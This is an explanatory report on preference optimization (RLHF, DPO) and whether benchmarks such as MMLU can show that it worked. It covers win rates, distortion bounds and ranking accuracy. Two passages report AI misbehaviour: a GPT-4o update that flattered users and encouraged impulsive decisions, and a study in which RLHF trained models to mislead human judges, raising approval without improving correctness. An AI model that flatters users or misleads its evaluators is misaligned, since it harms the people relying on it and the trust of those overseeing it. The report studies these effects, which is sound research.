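# Can general capability benchmarks measure whether preference optimization succeeded?

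## Preference optimization and the benchmarks used to judge it

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then shifts the model toward answers of the better kind. This normally happens after the model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The two best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which pursues the same goal with a simpler procedure, and many variants have followed.

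To show that a new variant of preference optimization works, many papers report scores on capability benchmarks alongside other evidence. These benchmarks are tests with fixed correct answers, such as MMLU (knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A reader who sees the average score rise by two points may conclude that the model learned the preferences. To judge whether that conclusion is sound, one has to know what the training does to a model, and a single comparison shows most of this.

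### One preference pair

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a DPO variant, includes answers from two differently trained models to the question of how long it would take to walk around the world. The first model divides the Earth's circumference of 40,075 km by a walking speed of 5 km/h, gets 8,015 hours and reports about 11 months. The second assumes eight hours of walking a day and gets roughly 1,002 days, or two years and nine months.

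Suppose a labeler sees both answers and picks the second. The prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "winning") and the rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "losing") then form a preference pair. The first answer contains no serious mistake, and it even warns that it ignores sleep. The labeler's choice records a judgment about which answer serves the person better, which no answer key could have settled.

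Before learning from such pairs, a model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates good answers written by people. Ouyang and colleagues had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and a team of 40 contractors supplied the labels. In later research the judge is often a model. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind most of the newer experiments described below, so "preference" in these papers can mean GPT-4's preference. The SFT model also serves as the reference model, which stays fixed so that training can measure how far the new model has moved from it.

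To turn a choice between two answers into something a computer can optimize, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a labeler prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. So even when the 1,002-day answer has a reward one point higher, about a quarter of labelers would pick the other one. Only the gap matters. Adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing, which will turn out to be useful.

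RLHF estimates the hidden reward with a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training aims to reduce the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point above the other answer and 1.31 when it scores one point below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the labeler's order.

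### From rewards to a changed model

With a reward model in hand, RLHF lets the language model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to raise the score. It does this under a penalty. The full objective, in the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the answers that the model in training generates. The second term is the KL divergence. To compute it, one samples answers from the model in training, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model, and averages the results. The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical. The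 setting β (beta) determines how strongly the model in training is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so a language model whose answers differ too much from them can get high scores that don't reflect quality. Without the penalty, the language model may also end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

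This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either answer about the walk, and the reward gap is 1. With β at 10, the ideal model writes the preferred answer 1.1 times as often as the rejected one. With β at 1 the factor is 2.7, and with β at 0.1 it is about 22,000. Small changes to each token (a word or piece of a word) can produce a factor that large. Making each of 300 tokens 3.4% more likely makes the whole answer about 22,000 times as likely.

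In the ideal solution, preference optimization reweights answers that the reference model could already give, with no term for knowing more chemistry or adding more reliably. Real training changes billions of shared parameters, so benchmark scores may well rise or fall, but these changes are side effects unless the preference pairs happened to reward chemistry or arithmetic.

DPO comes from reading the same equation backwards. If the ideal model follows from the reward, then the reward can be recovered from the model:

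$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to calculate, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so both answers in a pair share it, and in the Bradley–Terry model only the gap counts. It cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Write $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer $y$. The loss is then

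$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The average now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. The term $\rho(y_w)$ is how much likelier the preferred answer has become since training began, and $\rho(y_l)$ is the same for the rejected answer. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the 1,002-day answer and halves that of the 11-month one, the loss on this pair drops to 0.22 with β at 1, which leaves little to gain from it. With β at 0.1, the same shift lowers the loss only to 0.63, so training on the pair keeps changing the model. A high β therefore restrains a DPO model, even though the loss has no separate KL term, because the loss levels off while the model is still close to where it started.

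The value of β can have a large effect on the benchmark score. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B with ordinary DPO on the same data at five values of β. They then ran AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. After a correction for length, the model won 19.2% of the comparisons at a β of 0.01, 10.4% at 0.05 and 6.6% at 0.80. It had won 6.8% before preference optimization, so training at the highest β ran to completion without improving its score.

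Values of β do not carry over between methods, though. SimPO, a 2024 variant that drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token, sets β between 2.0 and 2.5. The candidate values for DPO in the same experiments were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

### The six tests

Most of the benchmark scores in these papers come from one suite of six tests, which the company Hugging Face assembled for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The last column below gives the number of solved examples the model sees before each question.

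| Test | Task | Examples shown |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects | 5 |
| ARC | Multiple-choice science questions from school exams | 25 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the sensible continuation of a short everyday scene | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | About 800 questions that invite a popular falsehood | 0 |
| WinoGrande | Deciding which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence | 5 |
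| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words, about 1,300 in the test set | 5 |

In five of the six benchmarks, the model does not write anything. The leaderboard's scoring code compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and counts the most likely one as its choice (for TruthfulQA, it adds up the probability on the true options). Only GSM8K requires a written solution, and the code checks only the final number. These scores do not measure whatever made the labeler prefer one answer about the walk, whether a realistic assumption or a clearer layout. TruthfulQA comes closest to an exception, because labelers tend to reward truthful answers.

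### How the suite became routine

Researchers have tested preference-trained models on public benchmarks since the modern form of RLHF began. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that their training lowered scores on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and called the loss an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training reduced the loss. They also doubted that such benchmarks reflected much of how customers used their product, since 46% of customer prompts asked for a piece of writing and 11% for brainstorming, while classification and questions about a supplied text together made up only 6%.

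Labelers also compared a plain SFT model with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public test-style tasks. They preferred the FLAN version to the SFT model only 30% of the time and the T0 version only 27%, against 73% for the model trained on human preferences. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the models' training data rather than their benchmark scores, but it is an early sign that being good at test-style tasks is different from being preferred.

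The current practice of reporting the six leaderboard tests in an appendix goes back to *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). They judged their method by AlpacaEval 2 and two other chat benchmarks, and used the six tests to see how preference optimization affects other tasks. They found no clear pattern. They compared ten methods and starting models in four settings and released the trained models, which made the exercise easy to repeat. FocalPO, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) and LSC-DPO (October) also report the six tests in an appendix and base their main claims on chat benchmarks that use a model as judge.

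Researchers interpret the six scores quite differently. Qu and colleagues are the most careful. They describe the results as a "capability-preservation check" and say that these are not their primary evidence of better alignment. Used this way, the table shows only whether the model lost capability during training. Pang and colleagues go a little further and report that their method is competitive with its rivals across the suite. They also say the suite covers multilingual ability, although all six tests are in English.

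*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten training methods and starting models on the leaderboard's newer suite, which replaced the six tests with harder ones and added a test of following instructions. It reports that a variant called ORPO consistently had the highest averages on the two base models, "indicating its effectiveness in aligning models with human preferences". The paper's own table supports that ranking only for Mistral 7B. On Llama 3 8B, ORPO averages 34.5, behind SLiC-HF (35.1), KTO (34.8) and SimPO (34.7). The claim about human preferences is a bigger problem, because no human or model in the experiment compared one answer with another. Other authors use averages of this kind to argue that one preference dataset is better than another.

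FocalPO's appendix uses leaderboard scores as evidence for the method but also questions their relevance to alignment. It reports that on Mistral 7B the average score rises from 59.9 for the SFT model to 60.9 with DPO and 62.7 with FocalPO. Some scores drop, however, including GSM8K, which falls from 38.8 before preference optimization to 33.0 after FocalPO. In discussing these drops, Liu and colleagues remark that leaderboards like this one are "somewhat unrelated to the specific goals of alignment". They may well be right, but if that excuses the fall in mathematics, the rise in the average can't count in FocalPO's favor either.

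### Measuring and merely correlating

The disagreement is about validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a particular thing. Validity is a property of the interpretation rather than of the test, so an MMLU score can be decent evidence of how much a model knows about exam subjects but poor evidence of whether it learned from 60,000 preference pairs.

The first of two easily confused claims is that a benchmark score measures preference learning. For this to be true, the score should rise because the model has learned the preferences, and stay the same when it has not. The makeup of the six tests counts against this claim, because none of them uses labelers' choices. The claim could still be true, since learning to give better answers could in principle affect the scores reliably.

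The other, weaker claim is that benchmark scores *correlate* with preference learning, so that models with higher scores tend to be the ones whose answers people prefer. This could be true even if the first claim is false. Ice cream sales rise with the temperature, so someone without a thermometer could use them as a rough guide. But if the shop halves its prices, sales can double without any change in the weather.

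For language models, the shared cause is size and training text. A bigger model trained on more and better text will usually know more and also write answers that people like more, so knowledge and preference should correlate across varied models. Preference optimization papers instead compare copies of one SFT model, each trained by a different method. Because the copies have the same size and earlier training, a correlation produced by those factors can't predict how the copies will differ. Some other correlation might hold among the copies, but showing it would require measurements from the copies themselves.

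The capability check is also flawed, because it would pass a model that training barely changed. Such a model, like the one Qu and colleagues trained with β at 0.80, should keep nearly all of its old scores.

Anyone comparing benchmark scores from before and after training needs to know whether a rise is evidence that preference learning succeeded, whether a fall is evidence against it, and whether the higher-scoring of two models might have learned less about the preferences.

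## Deciding what counts as success

Researchers who report that preference optimization worked may mean that the model learned the preferences in the dataset, that it writes answers people prefer, or that it is a better model overall. These outcomes often occur together, but one can occur without the others, in which case good evidence for it is not evidence for them.

### Three aims that can come apart

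Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, made a dataset that preferred answers with more bold section headings. Each preferred answer had three headings and each rejected answer had two. Before training, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word was a heading. Training with the labels swapped lowered the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. DPO succeeded by the rule used to label the data, but few people would probably want to read the resulting answers.

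Showing that a model learned the dataset's preferences requires checking that it agrees with the source of those preferences on prompts or pairs not used in training. The source may be a rule, a team of labelers or GPT-4.

The direct evidence that people prefer a new model's answers is its win rate, the share of prompts on which they choose its answer over a competitor's. A judge model often replaces the people, but it has its own biases. A model can learn its dataset well and still have a low win rate if its future users want something different from what the labelers wanted.

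Saying that a model is better overall is a much larger claim, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the training added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and its results on the company's standard evaluations, including mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and now describes the launch as "the wrong call".

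So neither users' approval nor good test scores settled whether the model was better. Judging that takes several kinds of tests, including capability benchmarks, safety tests and tests for particular behaviors. The set is never quite complete. OpenAI, for example, had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

### The win-rate theorem

For the two aims that concern preferences, a mathematical result narrows down what to measure. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) consider an evaluator who has only preference data. They set out two conditions that a score should meet to respect such data, and prove that only a form of win rate meets both.

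In their setup, prompts $x$ come from a distribution $p(x)$. The model writes an answer $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$, and a competitor writes $y_0$ with probability $p_0(y_0\mid x)$. The labeler prefers the model's answer with probability $P(y\succ y_0\mid x)$. An evaluation $\phi$ is any rule that turns these four quantities into a single number.

**Preference-consistency** covers the simplest possible case, with one prompt $x'$, a model that always answers $y'$ and a competitor that always answers $y_0'$. The score must then be

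$$\phi = h\big(P(y'\succ y_0'\mid x')\big)$$

for some strictly increasing function $h$. In words, the more likely the labeler is to prefer the answer, the higher the score. An evaluation without this property can give top marks to a model that writes only answers the labeler dislikes.

**Prevalence-consistency** requires each case to count in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a model behaves like model 1 with probability $a$ and like model 2 the rest of the time. Its score must be the matching average:

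$$\phi\big(a\,p_1+(1-a)\,p_2\big)=a\,\phi(p_1)+(1-a)\,\phi(p_2).$$

The same equation must hold for mixtures of two sets of prompts or two competitors. If 30% of the prompts ask for code, the results on those prompts make up 30% of the score.

The theorem states that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

$$\phi=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim p_0(y_0\mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

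When $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

The proof starts by splitting a model into models that each give a single answer. For example, a model that gives the 1,002-day answer about the walk 70% of the time and the 11-month answer 30% of the time is a mixture of two such models. By prevalence-consistency, its score is 0.7 times the first model's score plus 0.3 times the second's. Splitting the competitor and the prompts in the same way leaves only cases with one prompt, one answer and one rival answer, and by preference-consistency each of those cases scores $h(P)$. Adding these scores with their weights gives the formula. Conversely, any average of this form meets both conditions.

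Zhang and Ranganath use the result to show why a falling DPO loss does not guarantee a better model. The loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, however rarely the model writes them. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer with probability 0.4, the rejected answer with probability 0.5, and a much worse answer outside the dataset with probability 0.1. Training changes these to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. With β at 1, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.18, but the model now writes the worst answer three times out of four. Ranking accuracy on fixed pairs has the same weakness, and in practice it tracks win rate poorly.

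The theorem leaves some choices to the evaluator, including $h$. Suppose the labeler prefers model A's answer with probability 60% on every prompt, and model B's with probability 95% on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. Model A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57.5%. But if $h$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, model B has the higher average score, 0.78 to 0.41. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward that RLHF maximizes equals the average log-odds of winning plus a constant.

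The evaluator also chooses the prompts, the competitor and whose preferences to use. If the evaluator uses the dataset's prompts and labeler, the win rate measures how well the model acts on the preferences it was supposed to learn. If users judge answers to their own prompts, it measures whether they like the answers.

The training method alone doesn't show whether preference optimization succeeded, because optimization can fail even with the right objective and perfect information. In one experiment that had both, Zhang and Ranganath trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, using a judge model as the source of all preferences, and gave the training algorithm the judge's exact preference probabilities. With log-odds as $h$ and prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the same judge preferred the trained models to their own starting point in only 42% to 55% of comparisons,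 depending on β.

### MMLU accuracy under the two conditions

If the labeler's preferences were all reversed, so that they preferred the 11-month answer to the 1,002-day one, for example, a model with a 65% win rate would drop to 35%. Its MMLU accuracy wouldn't change, because that depends on exam questions and an answer key. A metric that stays the same when $P$ goes from 0.9 to 0.1 can't be a strictly increasing function of $P$, so MMLU accuracy fails preference-consistency.

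MMLU satisfies the equation for mixtures of prompts, but only trivially. It uses its own questions in place of the dataset's prompts, so if the score is 65 whatever the prompts are, then 65 equals $a\cdot65+(1-a)\cdot65$. The condition is meant to make the score reflect the prompts that the evaluator chose, and here those prompts have no influence on it.

The equation for mixtures of models fails because the leaderboard's code scores only each model's most probable option. If one model gives the correct option a probability of 45% and a wrong one 55%, it scores 0 on that question. A second model that gives the correct option 90% scores 1. An even mixture of the two gives the correct option 67.5% and so scores 1, but the equation gives one half.

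A small invented example shows how bad the mismatch can get. Each prompt in a dataset has a preferred and a rejected answer, and labelers pick the preferred one 80% of the time. The reference model writes each answer half the time and scores 65% on MMLU. Training produces two models from it:

| | Model P | Model R |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to every prompt in the dataset | Preferred | Rejected |
| Win rate against the reference model | 65% | 35% |
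| MMLU accuracy | 64% | 66% |

The win rates follow from the setup. Model P and the reference model write the same answer half the time, and each of these ties counts as a 50% chance of a win for P. When their answers differ, P wins with probability 80%. The MMLU scores are made up, but they are possible because the exam questions are not among the dataset's prompts. Anyone choosing by MMLU score would pick the model that learned the opposite of what the labelers wanted.

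Geng and colleagues trained a real model somewhat like R. For each of 50,000 prompts, they collected one answer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one from a weaker 3B Llama model. They then used DPO to train the 8B model to prefer its own answers, and in a second run reversed every label. Across eight tests, the starting model averaged 63.9, the model with the correct labels 64.3 and the one with reversed labels 63.2. Reversing every label therefore lowered the average by 1.1 points. On GSM8K the gap was 0.8 points, or about ten questions, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the model with reversed labels did better, 72.1 to 71.4.

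The average did at least improve. But the preferred answers came from the more capable model, so they were presumably correct more often, and the pairs therefore contained information about correctness. If the pairs differed only in tone or layout, there would be less reason to expect even that improvement.

### Preferences that reward correct answers

Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to evaluations "based on preference data alone". Their theorem is therefore no reason to ignore an answer key when one is available, or to stop caring whether answers are true. The preferences themselves can also reflect correctness.

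Take the extreme case. Every prompt is a mathematics problem, and the labeler always prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one and tosses a coin when both are right or both are wrong. If the model solves a share $a$ of the problems and the competitor a share $c$, the model's win rate is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-c}{2}.$$

A model that solves 80% of the problems wins 55% of comparisons with one that solves 70%. Accuracy and win rate always rank models in the same order here, so a benchmark of such problems would be a good measure of preference learning.

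Real labelers are some way from this. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three factual errors in one answer of each pair, tried to leave the style unchanged, and asked three annotators which answer they preferred. The annotators declared a tie 18% of the time and picked the more accurate answer in about 77% of the remaining cases. Accuracy clearly mattered to them, but they still preferred the answer with the planted errors in almost a quarter of the comparisons they decided.

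The answers in ordinary pairs also differ in many other ways. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) found that preference scores give too little weight to factual accuracy, and that an answer's assertiveness distorts how many factual errors annotators perceive in it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes experiments that trained models to win this kind of approval. RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 9 points on question answering and by 14 points on programming, while correctness barely increased.

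How much a benchmark overlaps with the target therefore depends on the dataset. Three facts about the dataset help in estimating the overlap: what share of the pairs differ in correctness, how often the preferred answer in those pairs is the correct one, and whether the subjects match those of the benchmark. Papers that report the six leaderboard tests rarely give this information, so readers can only guess at the overlap.

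### The developer's objection

Many developers would object that the 60,000 labels are only a means to a good model. If the model turns out good, they would not care how faithfully it learned the labels.

The main experiment by Geng and colleagues makes the objection look strong. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. For every prompt, the preferred answer came from the 3B version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and the rejected answer from the 1.5B version. No person or model judged any of the answers. After DPO, the average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on far larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, gave 63.0. The researchers never established how well their model had learned to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1.5B model's, but it would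 be unreasonable to fault them for that.

Claiming that a recipe produces a better model doesn't require showing that the model learned the preferences. Eleven benchmark scores are excellent evidence that the recipe raises scores on those eleven tests, and decent evidence that it produces a more capable model. But validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, a principle that *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. Replacing "it learned the preferences" with "it is a better model" changes the interpretation, so one has to weigh the evidence again.

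Anyone making the new claim has to say what the model is better at and defend that list, which is where OpenAI failed. They also need a control to show that the gain came from the preferences rather than from some general effect of further training. Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in their smaller experiment, and the gain disappeared. Researchers presenting a new way of learning from preferences, however, can't fall back on this objection, because their paper is about how well the method learns from preferences.

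### Users who want different things

So far this report has treated "the labeler" as one person with one set of preferences. Real users disagree, so a method can fit their comparisons correctly and still serve them badly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify this shortfall in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

In the paper's model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A user prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(k\,[u(y_1)-u(y_2)]\big)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model applied to one person at a time. The number $k$ controls how reliably people choose the answer they like better. The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the β that keeps a model close to its reference model. At $k=4.6$, someone choosing between their most and least favorite answers picks the least favorite 1% of the time.

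Suppose 18% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, while the other 82% get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. With $k$ at 4.6, the first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second chooses B 61% of the time, so A wins 49.6% of all comparisons. A reward model that fits these data perfectly ranks B slightly higher, and RLHF with a weak enough penalty will produce a model that always writes B. The average utility is then 0.082, whereas always writing A would have given 0.18.

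A choice carries little information about how much the user cares. The enthusiasts' utility gap is ten times as large as everyone else's, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split. The win rate has the same problem and also favors B. An evaluator who follows the theorem exactly can still choose the answer that leaves people worse off on average.

Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations of users. The best achievable model has to respect the same limit on KL divergence. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

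$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

even with unlimited data. At $k=4.6$ this is 2.34, so in the worst case even the best method delivers less than half of the possible average utility. A method called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this bound. It looks for a model that no rival within the KL limit would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF and DPO do worse, and with a KL limit their distortion can grow exponentially with $k$.

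*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original, traces that exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers in the preference data and the answers the reference model tends to write. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The condition matters in practice because many experiments reuse datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models.

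All these bounds assume that everyone gets the same model behavior. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead let the behavior depend on which groups a user belongs to. If half the users want only A and the other half want only B, any single policy has an average utility of one half, while a policy that can respond differently to each group can reach 1. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, against 1.28 for NLHF. They needed the ratings to calculate those figures, because a choice between two coffees doesn't show how much better one was than the other.

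## Testing the model on held-out preference pairs

Measuring a win rate requires someone to judge new answers every time the model changes. Testing on held-out preference pairs takes less work because it reuses existing labels. The researcher keeps some pairs out of training, then uses the probabilities the trained model assigns to the two answers in each pair to check how often it ranks the preferred one higher. The model doesn't have to generate any answers.

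Unlike an MMLU score, the result of this test depends on which answers the labelers chose. But as Zhang and Ranganath note in their case for win rate, the test pairs may contain answers that the model would almost never write. A model can learn to tell good answers from bad ones without learning to write the good ones.

### Ranking accuracy and implicit reward accuracy

Researchers use two measures of accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which training multiplied the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's, so that $\rho(y_w)>\rho(y_l)$ in the notation of the DPO loss. The name comes from DPO's derivation, where $\beta\log\rho(y)$ stands in for the reward.

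The two measures can disagree, as these invented probabilities from before and after training show:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Ranking | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | 4% → 3% | Wrong | Correct |
| 8% → 6% | 2% → 3% | Correct | Wrong |
| 1% → 0.5% | 4% → 0.1% | Correct | Correct |

In the top row, training moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. In the middle row, the model already ranked the answers correctly, and training weakened that ranking. In the bottom row, the model passes both tests, but both answers have become rarer, and it now writes something else more than 99% of the time. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that implicit reward accuracy alone doesn't establish that a model's answers have improved.

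Papers use "preference accuracy" for either measure, and some mix the two. *AgenticGen* (2026), which trains a system to plan advertising videos, reports that DPO raised preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%. The lower figure is based on the probabilities that the SFT model assigns, and the higher one on the DPO model's implicit reward. This mismatch probably has little effect on the reported gain, because if the SFT model was also the reference model, as is usual, its implicit rewards would all be tied, which counts as 50%. But the comparison doesn't show whether the DPO model gives the better plan a higher probability.

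### What perfect training would achieve

A model can fail the ranking test even after perfect training, because β holds it to a reference model that may favor the wrong answer. The ideal solution from the first section shows by how much. Dividing the ideal probability of the preferred answer by that of the rejected one cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta}.$$

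Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\alpha=\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, so the exponential of the reward gap is simply the odds, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Substituting gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that this holds for both RLHF and DPO when the data contain the true proportions of raters who prefer each response. They define idealized ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which the right-hand side exceeds 1.

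Suppose the reference model favors the 11-month answer about the walk by 4 to 1, while 70% of raters prefer the 1,002-day answer. With β at 1, perfect training makes the 1,002-day answer $\frac14\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}=0.58$ times as likely as the 11-month answer, so the model still favors the answer most raters reject. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the raters' odds and raises the ratio to 1.36, which corrects the ranking. The ranking changes at a β of about 0.61. At 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the ratio is about 1,200.

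At β = 1 the model still passes the implicit reward test, because the ratio has risen from 0.25 to 0.58. Researchers disagree about whether the wrong ranking is a failure in that case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, think it is for DPO. They show that the loss can fall while the model still favors rejected answers, and propose a variant with an extra term that pushes the preferred answer ahead. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the variant won 26.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, against 25.1% for DPO.

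They also conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different goals in such cases, which is hard to reconcile with the derivation above, where both methods have the same optimum. They accept that for RLHF the wrong ranking is the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It seems fairer to blame the choice of β or of the reference model, since a researcher who sets a high β is choosing to keep the model's changes small.

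### How models from 2023 and 2024 scored

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models on six datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. The models included GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, as well as four that had gone through preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tülu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO. On most datasets these four scored below 60%. On the test split of Anthropic's helpfulness dataset they ranked 46% to 47% of the pairs correctly, and 51% to 53% when the researchers averaged the log probability over each answer's tokens.

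Models scored almost the same before and after preference training. On the Anthropic pairs, Zephyr went from 46.2% to 46.5% and Tülu 2 from 46.7% to 46.1%. On one easy dataset of synthetic answers, several models reached about 94% using the per-token average, whether or not they had undergone preference training.

These scores are limited evidence of how well training worked, because developers often don't say which data they trained on, and a model may have scored badly on preferences that nobody tried to teach it. To measure how far the models fell short of perfect training, Chen and colleagues calculated the idealized accuracy at five values of β from 0.01 to 10. They used AlpacaFarm, a dataset with four raters' votes on each pair. The gap between a model's actual accuracy and the median idealized accuracy was smallest for Gemma 7B IT, at 19 points (54% against 73%, per token), and largest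 for Llama 2 7B Chat, at 59 points (40% against 99%, whole-answer probabilities).

The sizes of these gaps are doubtful. For Zephyr, the lowest idealized accuracy with whole-answer probabilities is 90%, which should be the value at a β of 10. But at that setting, even a unanimous vote, counted as 99.9%, can only double the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. Zephyr's SFT model ranked about 42% of the pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, the rejected answer would have to be ahead by a factor of less than two in almost half of all pairs. That is implausible for answers of many tokens. The per-token figures have a different problem, because the formula applies only to the probabilities of whole answers.

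Their training experiment gives firmer evidence because it is clear what the models should have learned. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Anthropic data, three times each, and tracked how the models ranked the answers in 1,000 *training* pairs. When Pythia's loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because DPO widened the margin between the two answers in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

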